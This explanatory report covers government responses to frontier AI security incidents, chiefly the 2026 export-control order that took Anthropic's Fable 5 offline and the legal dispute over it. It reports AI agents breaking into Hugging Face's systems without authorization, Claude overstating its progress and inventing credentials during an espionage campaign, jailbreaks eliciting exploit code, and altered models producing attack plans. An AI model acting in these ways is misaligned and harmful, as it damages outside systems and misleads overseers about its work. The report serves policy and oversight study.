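# How governments respond to security incidents in frontier AI models

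## What counts as a security incident in a frontier model, and who in government handles it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build these models and sell access to them for work such as writing, research and programming. The models have also become good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A security incident is a failure of the controls on that skill, and governments now have to decide how to respond to such failures. A researcher may discover that the controls don't work, a spy may use the model against someone else, or the developer's own systems may carry out an attack. In the United States, no single office handles all of these incidents.

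A dangerous capability is an ability that could help somebody do severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. The label is awkward in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that attackers need the same skill to find a hole in a system that defenders need to patch it. A developer that trained the skill out of a model would take it away from defenders as well as attackers.

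So developers mostly keep the capability and put safeguards around it. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from abusing what a model can do, such as training it to refuse certain requests, banning accounts, or limiting who gets access. One kind, the safety classifier, matters a great deal in the disputes of 2026. It is a smaller AI system that scans requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic described such classifiers in May 2025 and later built a set aimed at cyberattacks into Fable 5, a model it released to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the guarded version of a model called Mythos. Anthropic had given the full version only to selected partners, CNN's Hadas Gold reports in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*.

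A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unblocks a single behaviour. Anthropic suspects no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. It considers every safeguard in the industry vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and thinks somebody will probably find universal ones in time. The company has an obvious interest in making narrow jailbreaks sound ordinary. But if it is right, an official who hears only that a jailbreak exists has learned very little and needs to ask how much it unblocks and whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

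### Three kinds of incident

The clearest example of a jailbreak incident is from June 2026, when researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly got past Fable 5's safeguards, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The Commerce Department responded with an order that led Anthropic to take the model offline. A jailbreak can count as an incident even if nobody has been harmed, so the argument is about how severe the harm could be if someone misused the model.

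An outside attacker can misuse a model to harm others. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used its Claude model to run much of an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic supplied the tool, detected the group and wrote the main account of the campaign, so officials have reason both to thank the company and to question it.

In an agent break-in, a developer's own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) enter outside computer systems without authorization. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developer has to explain its own conduct in such cases, since no foreign spy is to blame.

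An incident can belong to more than one kind. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that the 2025 attackers had worked hard to get around the company's safeguards, so the misuse also involved a jailbreak. The classification still affects whom officials question first. After a jailbreak, they ask the developer about its safeguards. After misuse, they also ask about the attacker and the victims. After an agent break-in, they ask how the developer lost control of its own systems.

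### Who handles it, and who can compel an answer

Eight bodies, or kinds of body, do most of the work in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

| Body | What it does | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, US Commerce Department | Controls exports of sensitive goods and technology | Yes. It can require a licence, and breaking the rules carries penalties |
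| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US Commerce Department | Tests frontier models | No. It relies on developers' cooperation |
| National Cyber Director, White House | Advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies | No. The office does not regulate companies |
| Congressional committees | Question companies and agencies, hold hearings | Yes, by subpoena, though they usually begin with a request |
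| Federal Trade Commission | Acts against unfair and deceptive business practices | Yes. It can demand documents and bring cases |
| State attorneys general | Enforce state law, including consumer protection | Yes, by subpoena and lawsuit, within the limits of state law |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests frontier models and their safeguards for the British government | No. Developers give it access voluntarily |
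| EU AI Office, European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | Yes. It can demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can impose fines |

The two bodies with the most hands-on knowledge of the models, CAISI and UK AISI, have to ask for access. The American bodies that can give orders mostly got their powers for other purposes. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau has traditionally overseen trade in sensitive goods, and CNAS describes the June 2026 order as the first use of export-control authority to restrict an AI model.

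The legal tools available to state attorneys general are a similarly poor fit for these incidents. Gold reports that Florida is suing OpenAI and has opened a criminal investigation of it over alleged harm to children and a mass shooting at Florida State University in which ChatGPT may have "aided and abetted" the gunman. OpenAI rejects the allegations. A case about a chatbot and a shooting differs from one about software that breaks into networks, but a state would have to use many of the same legal tools in both.

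### Public and private tools

Officials can act publicly, through a statement, an open letter, a hearing or a published order. They can also act privately, by phone, in a closed briefing, through an unpublished letter, or by negotiating a condition that the company then presents as its own decision. Some private actions are legally binding, such as an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department tells a company that a specific export now needs a licence.

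Congress used closed briefings heavily in the spring of 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), the two companies briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new cyber-capable models. Anthropic was withholding its Mythos Preview model from public release at the time. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported another closed-door session at which Anthropic demonstrated Mythos live to members. The committee's Democrats also asked for a classified briefing. Legislators can learn much more about a model from such sessions than from a hearing, but voters and rival experts who might have objected get only a participant's summary.

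Some private letters to AI companies become public through the press. Axios obtained one that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent to OpenAI about a planned subcommittee investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, published by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Negotiated conditions are harder to identify from outside. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the company promised designated government partners expanded early access to future ones, Quartz (2026) reported. The timing is consistent with a bargain, but also with the company volunteering access to repair relations.

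### The senators' letter of July 2024

The habits that officials brought to the incidents of 2026 date back at least to 2024. On 22 July of that year, five U.S. senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (U.S. Senate, 2024). They were responding to press reports about OpenAI's safety and employment practices, not to a break-in by a model, and they gave Altman about three weeks to answer twelve numbered questions. These included whether OpenAI would honour its pledge to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research, whether it would stop enforcing agreements that barred former employees from criticizing it, and how it planned to keep foreign adversaries from stealing a model.

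Four of the five signatories were Democrats, and the fifth, Angus King of Maine, was an independent. Within days, Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sent his own letter, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). Grassley focused on non-disclosure agreements that might keep employees from warning regulators, a subject he had pursued in other industries for over a decade. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked for information to help them judge "whether federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024).

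Altman could decline all of these requests without legal penalty. The one with the most lasting relevance was probably the senators' ninth question, which asked OpenAI to commit to giving government agencies its next foundation model for testing before deployment. In June 2026, an executive order made a similar voluntary request of AI companies in general, for cybersecurity vetting.

### Congress and the espionage report of November 2025

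The first major test involving an actual attack came on 13 November 2025, when Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). By the company's account, it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Several intrusions succeeded. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes overstated its progress and made up credentials that did not work.

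Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, warned about unregulated AI the same day, Common Dreams reported. On 26 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a letter signed by three Republican chairmen. It credited the company with a "central role" in detecting and disrupting the campaign and asked Amodei to testify in December. The letter was an invitation, not a subpoena, and Graham appeared in Amodei's place. Google also sent a vice president, Royal Hansen, instead of the Google Cloud chief executive the committee had invited.

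Two senators, a New Hampshire Democrat and an Iowa Republican, took their questions to the executive branch instead. On 2 December, Hassan and Ernst (2025) sent six questions to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They asked which agencies were investigating, whether the group had targeted US government agencies or contractors, and whether his office had seen any similar attack. Their first question was when Anthropic had told the government about the campaign. Nearly three weeks after publication, they apparently did not know whether that had happened in September or much later.

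Congress had little information beyond Anthropic's own account. Of the nine footnotes in the Hassan and Ernst letter, eight cite Anthropic's report and the other cites a statute. CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* reported that some outside experts asked for technical details that defenders could use, while others doubted how much the attackers had done without human expertise. Anthropic's wording also spread to Congress. Its announcement referred to an "inflection point" in cybersecurity, and the committee's letter attributed the phrase to Anthropic and the press. By the hearing, Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired it, was using the phrase without attribution.

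That hearing took place on 17 December 2025. The official record, House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows lawmakers who were worried and unsure what to do. Ogles thanked Anthropic for its report. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, was also grateful but pressed Graham on why detection had taken about two weeks. He then asked the witnesses whether the country shouldn't set baseline standards for commercial AI products. Only Hansen replied, describing Google's own security framework and an industry coalition. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, doubted that Congress could regulate the technology at all because "It is too fast."

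Democrats spent much of their time on the administration, especially President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Two exchanges dealt more directly with who handles an incident. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican, wanted to thank whichever division of the Department of Homeland Security had been working with Anthropic, but Graham could not name one. Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked how much the department and its cybersecurity agency can see when somebody misuses an AI tool, and Graham wasn't familiar with that either. He may have been the wrong person to ask, since he is a technical lead and not a liaison officer, but nobody else in the room supplied an answer.

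Graham suggested that both industry and government keep testing what models can do, and called for quick channels for sharing threat intelligence. Ogles raised the idea of a bipartisan working group. According to LaCasse's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, nobody proposed concrete legislation.

### The closed-door demonstration of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and a research centre of the Department of Homeland Security invited all House members to a private session with what the organizers called "jailbroken" AI. The term was imprecise, because a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model whose safeguards are still in place, and the centre was showing models with their refusals switched off. A developer can respond to a jailbreak by improving its classifiers, but it can't make that repair to an altered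 copy that somebody else is running.

The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) reprints Politico's account of the demonstration. The organizers used American and foreign models and concealed the models' names. In the centre's research, users had asked an ordinary model and an altered one to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, but the altered one produced a step-by-step plan.

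Members came out shaken. Andrew Garbarino of New York, the committee's chairman, had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds". Gabe Evans of Colorado described models answering questions about building a nuclear bomb. August Pfluger of Texas called it "really scary". Ogles was struck by how much of this was available off the shelf, which he thought raised the odds "that the wrong person gets their hands on this."

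All four are Republicans, though the session was bipartisan, and the committee's page carries the line "House Republicans see inside the adversary's playbook". Their remarks are about how readily the models answered. Whether the answers would have worked is a separate question and harder to judge in an afternoon. A fluent plan for a nuclear weapon may be worthless, but a list of places to find a congressman would probably be of some use to an attacker. None of the four proposed a rule for developers in the remarks Politico quoted.

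Three weeks later, a group in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked Cairncross, whose office can convene companies but cannot give them orders, to bring agencies and industry together on a plan. AI systems were finding software flaws faster than anyone could handle the reports, and the members wanted the plan to address that volume and give trusted defenders controlled access to the tools.

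## How did a reported jailbreak lead the US government to take a model offline?

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. By Friday night, customers had lost access to both. Officials and executives had settled the matter by phone and in an unpublished letter, so the chronology relies on a few documents, a few named people and many unnamed sources with an interest in defending one side.

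### Before the release

Officials were already unhappy about who could use Mythos. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the order. The White House said it did so because the company had given access to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a fuller account from The Washington Post, in which the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organizations that would get Mythos. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Some news accounts suggested the firm was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global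 telecommunications company after the government asked it to.

The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government networks, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the NSA already wanted these controls when Amazon warned the administration.

Accounts differ on whether the government cleared the release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had announced the date to officials several times and nobody objected. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote only that the US government had taken part in testing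 the safeguards. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials complained that Anthropic had not waited for the clearinghouse planned under Executive Order 14409, signed a week earlier. The review under that order was voluntary, and the clearinghouse did not exist yet.

### How Amazon's report reached the administration

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in the days after its release. They found prompts that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

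Two people familiar with Amazon described what followed. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a previously scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. He brought up the finding, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy reached Bessent the same day and described the jailbreak, but also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

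Other reporting suggests the warning was less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that a source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model. Amazon's only on-the-record statement is consistent with either version. A spokesperson said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and declined to give details.

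Amazon may not have been the only company to raise concerns. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other firms called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* cites one person who said Jassy was among several technology leaders who contacted officials. Neither outlet names the others or reports whether they had found anything themselves, which matters because five companies repeating Amazon's finding would be much weaker evidence than five independent discoveries.

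### The calls of 11 and 12 June

The officials' account became public mainly through Politico on 13 June. After Jassy's warning, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles held an emergency meeting. According to a summary of the story by the Korean outlet Digital Today, they took about 75 minutes to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by phone, and three calls followed. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) cites a White House official who said they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". The officials urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily. He asked for more time and information but promised nothing, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

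Politico also quoted a description of the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours", which IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* repeats. David Sacks, a White House adviser and long-standing critic of Anthropic, gave the government's side under his own name. He wrote on X that weekend that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. According to Sacks, the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly when he refused.

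Anthropic's version also comes from unnamed sources. One told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it would not describe. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that no official had raised such a threat before. In the conversations that followed, Amodei and his colleagues argued that the bypass was simple, that people could do the same with other models, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safeguards.

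Both sides agree that officials wanted the model taken offline, and that Amodei thought the finding too minor to justify that and did not agree to it. They disagree about how long he had and how much he knew. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on the phone with Anthropic early on Friday, which is hard to reconcile with a first warning at 1 pm. But a 90-minute deadline starting then would have expired at 2:30, and the letter did not arrive until almost three hours later, so there was probably more discussion than the ultimatum alone suggests.

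Anthropic's statement that evening is a more useful guide to what Amodei knew than either set of anonymous quotations. The company complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence", but also wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. So it had most likely read Amazon's findings but had not learned how the government had interpreted them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also phoned Amodei that day at President Trump's direction. He told Amodei that the problem needed a quick solution and warned him that a letter was on its way. This account comes from an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), published three weeks later.

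### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that it was an is-informed letter signed by Lutnick. It was therefore a private notice to one company, but Anthropic announced it the same night. Reuters had seen a copy by Monday, and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. For the first few days, the public had to rely on Anthropic and press leaks to learn what the government had ordered.

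Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central passage, which required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before sending either model abroad or giving access to any "foreign person", whatever country that person was in. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply.

Bloomberg and Reuters described the letter's reasons differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Reuters reported that he acted because officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick seems to have named the danger that the legal provision covers without offering evidence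 that these models had created it. Neither agency reports that the letter mentioned a jailbreak. The public learned of the jailbreak from Anthropic, and a day later from Sacks.

### Why everyone lost access

On its face, the order let Americans keep using both models, but Anthropic shut them off for Americans too because of how export law defines an export. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, called a "deemed export," like a shipment abroad. The order therefore barred Anthropic from giving access to a French student in Boston as well as one in Paris, and to its own foreign employees.

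To obey the order while still serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know which users were American. The company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. By its own count, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Users lost access at about 10 pm that Friday, though older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

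Anthropic told its customers that it believed the situation was a misunderstanding. But according to the US official who spoke to Axios in July, Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realizing that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If this account is accurate, the administration used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from everyone. However, it is one person's retelling, given after the government had obtained its concessions, when its officials had a reason to make the outcome look planned.

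### Two weeks of talks

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. A company spokesperson and an administration official separately described the meeting to the press. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, had spoken several times over the weekend with Lutnick and Cairncross. Sacks wrote on X that "the ball is in Anthropic's court."

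The talks had stopped without a result by Tuesday, according to Fortune. On Wednesday, Amodei and Trump attended the same roundtable at the G7 summit in France. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and jointly develop a way to judge when a jailbreak is dangerous. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of House members wrote to Lutnick the same day to ask why he had imposed the restrictions and whether Anthropic's competitors should expect the same.

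Most of what is known about the talks comes from the US official who described Lutnick's calls. Anthropic's engineers came to show that they had already solved the problem and were only fine-tuning. The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, told them that the changes were not good enough. The engineers made more fixes, and the agency heads gradually approved them. The White House science office, Cairncross and Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, also took part, according to various sources. One source was struck by how many agencies had become involved in a single technical issue.

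In its published account, Anthropic instead emphasises its work with the government to train a better safety classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier now blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic, but also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

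An unnamed official says CAISI rejected Anthropic's early fixes, while Anthropic says CAISI praised even the safeguards in place before them. Both accounts could be true, since testers can think well of a system overall and still insist that its developer fix a particular weakness. But both are secondhand reports of CAISI's opinion, and each favors the side giving it.

It is also unclear how much officials asked for at the start. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which the government insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. If officials did start with that demand, they must have settled for less, because Anthropic was still not promising such guardrails on the day the controls ended.

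### The partial release of 26 June

Although Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, it came back before Fable 5. Lutnick allowed this in another private letter, dated 26 June. Semafor first reported the letter, and *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes from a copy. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. The approved group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

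Lutnick had to mention the foreign employees because an approved American company would otherwise have faced the same problem as Anthropic and had to sort its staff by nationality.

He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and with a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases", which he did not explain. He also reserved the right to change the scope of the licence requirement if circumstances changed, and the list of organizations "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

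This gave the Commerce Department a say over individual customers. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly objected to "the government picking the customers". His company had just limited its own GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request.

### The terms of 30 June

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter dated 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he addressed it to Brown; the letter of 12 June had gone to Amodei. Lutnick also announced the decision on X, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

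The conditions are known because several news organizations saw the letter. In the wording given by Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to:

- "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models";
- work "diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- inform the government of any malicious activity.

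Ghaffary and Eastland, in Bloomberg's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, quote the first promise as to "deter" security risks, not to "detect" them. One of the two words is presumably a mistake. Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times also use "detecting", and they report that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if Anthropic does not keep its promises.

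Anthropic published four commitments of its own the same day:

1. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. They can test both before broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
2. It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the government. It will share the new safeguards it builds in response, send officials its threat-intelligence reports before publication, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409.
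3. It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.
4. It will work with the government and its competitors toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The two lists overlap but differ. Lutnick's letter covers "any" malicious activity, while Anthropic promised to report only "significant" jailbreaks and misuse. A service with hundreds of millions of users must see some malicious activity every hour, so reporting all of it could take far more work. Anthropic also offered computing power and joint research, which are not among the letter's conditions quoted in the press. Neither list specifies how many days of early access the government gets or how quickly it must be notified. Anthropic left Lutnick's reservation out of its post, so people who read only the post might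 think the whole arrangement was a voluntary partnership.

It is hard to tell how much of this was a concession, because Anthropic wrote that the commitments include both work it was already doing with the government and new proposals, without saying which were which. It had been testing models with federal partners for almost two years. The company also asked Congress to write the rules into "strong regulation" that applies equally to every frontier developer, which would in effect replace arrangements like this one.

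Users around the world got Fable 5 back on Wednesday, 1 July. Mythos 5 returned to a much smaller group. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for it, but the company wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to the rest of its domestic and international partners, so officials still had influence over who could use the model.

### What officials never explained

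The government has not published the evidence behind the order. Its fullest account on the record came from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked him about the report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of what could go wrong if the model spread.

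When asked whether his own bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was CAISI's job, but he did not say when CAISI had done it. Barely a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter, so either the testers worked extremely fast or the evaluation relied largely on work done before Amazon's warning. The second possibility would fit the reports that the NSA wanted controls before the release. The US official who spoke to Axios said only that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention.

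Kessler also testified that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter does not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter. Removing the controls, by contrast, required informal consultation.

It is uncertain whether the jailbreak was the main reason for the order. Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Including Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials were also worried about foreign access. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) reported, citing one person, that the administration acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson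 said the White House had never raised this with the company, and no official has publicly confirmed it. A simpler explanation is that the two products share an underlying model, so the lawyers wrote the order to cover both.

It is just as unclear what satisfied the government. On the evening the controls ended, neither side gave details of what had changed (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic then described the new classifier it used to deal with Amazon's technique. But Lutnick had ordered the company to keep out foreign nationals, and Anthropic has not announced any way to check users' nationality. It restored Fable 5 for users of every nationality in the countries it serves. The company's post describes no change to Mythos 5's safeguards.

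Lutnick explained the decision by saying that his department had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. He did not say how it measured those risks or what level would bring the controls back. An unnamed administration official came closest to giving a threshold, telling Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. By September, Lutnick was saying that his department trusted the company. "They've done what we asked," he told an interviewer, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), but he did not list what the department had asked for.

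## Did the government have the legal power to do it?

No court ruled on the June 2026 order, so the question is still open. Under the published rules, the Commerce Department had good grounds for keeping foreign nationals away from the files that make up Anthropic's models. It had much weaker grounds for stopping foreign customers from querying those models, and the customer ban took Fable 5 offline.

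### How export control works

President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes the Act as the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these regulations to control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter may need a licence because of the item itself, or because of who will use it and for what.

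The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner. The deemed-export rule, which cut off the French student in Boston, covers only releases of technology and source code. Permanent residents and certain protected groups are exempt, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*, so a French student with a green card could have kept using the model.

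Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a company releases technology when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals the technology or its source code, or when somebody passes it on in speech or writing. For example, an engineer releases technology by showing a foreign visitor the blueprint of a controlled jet engine, but not by letting the visitor fly in a plane with that engine. Much of the dispute over Fable 5 is about whether a conversation with a model is more like seeing the blueprint or flying in the plane.

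### A licence requirement by private letter

Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both say the June 2026 order was an is-informed letter. Such a letter binds a single company immediately, without a public rule, whereas export rules normally bind every company and appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The bureau had sent such letters before, mainly about computer chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the bureau fairly regularly sent letters requiring licences to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to specific buyers that might be involved with weapons of mass destruction. Broader public restrictions often followed. Nvidia received letters about products bound for China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The earlier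 letters dealt with physical goods and a known destination, while Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person worldwide.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One was section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the part of the 2018 Act on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert cited in the Miami Herald said the department had never used that power before. Congress expressly allowed interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required", so a letter is a lawful way to use the power.

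The secretary may control a technology only after agencies have identified it through an interagency process. The agencies must weigh how far other countries have developed the technology and how controls would affect its development in the United States, and they must allow a period for public comment. Fable 5 had been public for three days, which left no time for comments on that model. The statute limits even interim controls to technology "identified pursuant to" the process, though Commerce could argue that Congress allowed them because emergencies can't wait.

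House members raised this problem with Lutnick on 18 June in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. In his July testimony, as S&P Global reports it, Kessler compared the department's letter with an ordinary licence application, which leaves open whether agencies first had to identify the technology together.

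Lutnick's other provision was § 744.22 of the regulations, on military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) introduced these controls. They let the bureau require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in any of several countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea.

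Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities, as described in the public record, gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the firm calls it unprecedented to use that risk to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country. A defender of the order could fairly argue that there is reason to distrust what customers claim about themselves, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account under a French name. But that is a poor reason to lock out a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic has employed for years.

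Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, officials review these applications with a presumption of denial.

### Does asking a model a question export anything?

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic sent the weights to a laboratory in Shanghai, that would be much like sending a blueprint.

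Customers never receive the model's weights or see its design or source code. A question typed in Paris travels to a server in the United States, where the model computes an answer, and the server sends back text. The Harvard essay therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call the exchange a release. It cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology isn't one either.

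The bureau had also given more specific guidance on cloud services. According to Mayer Brown, it concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. Lutnick's letter nevertheless treated remote access to a model as something the department could control.

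In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power today. The bill is decent but not conclusive evidence of that, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

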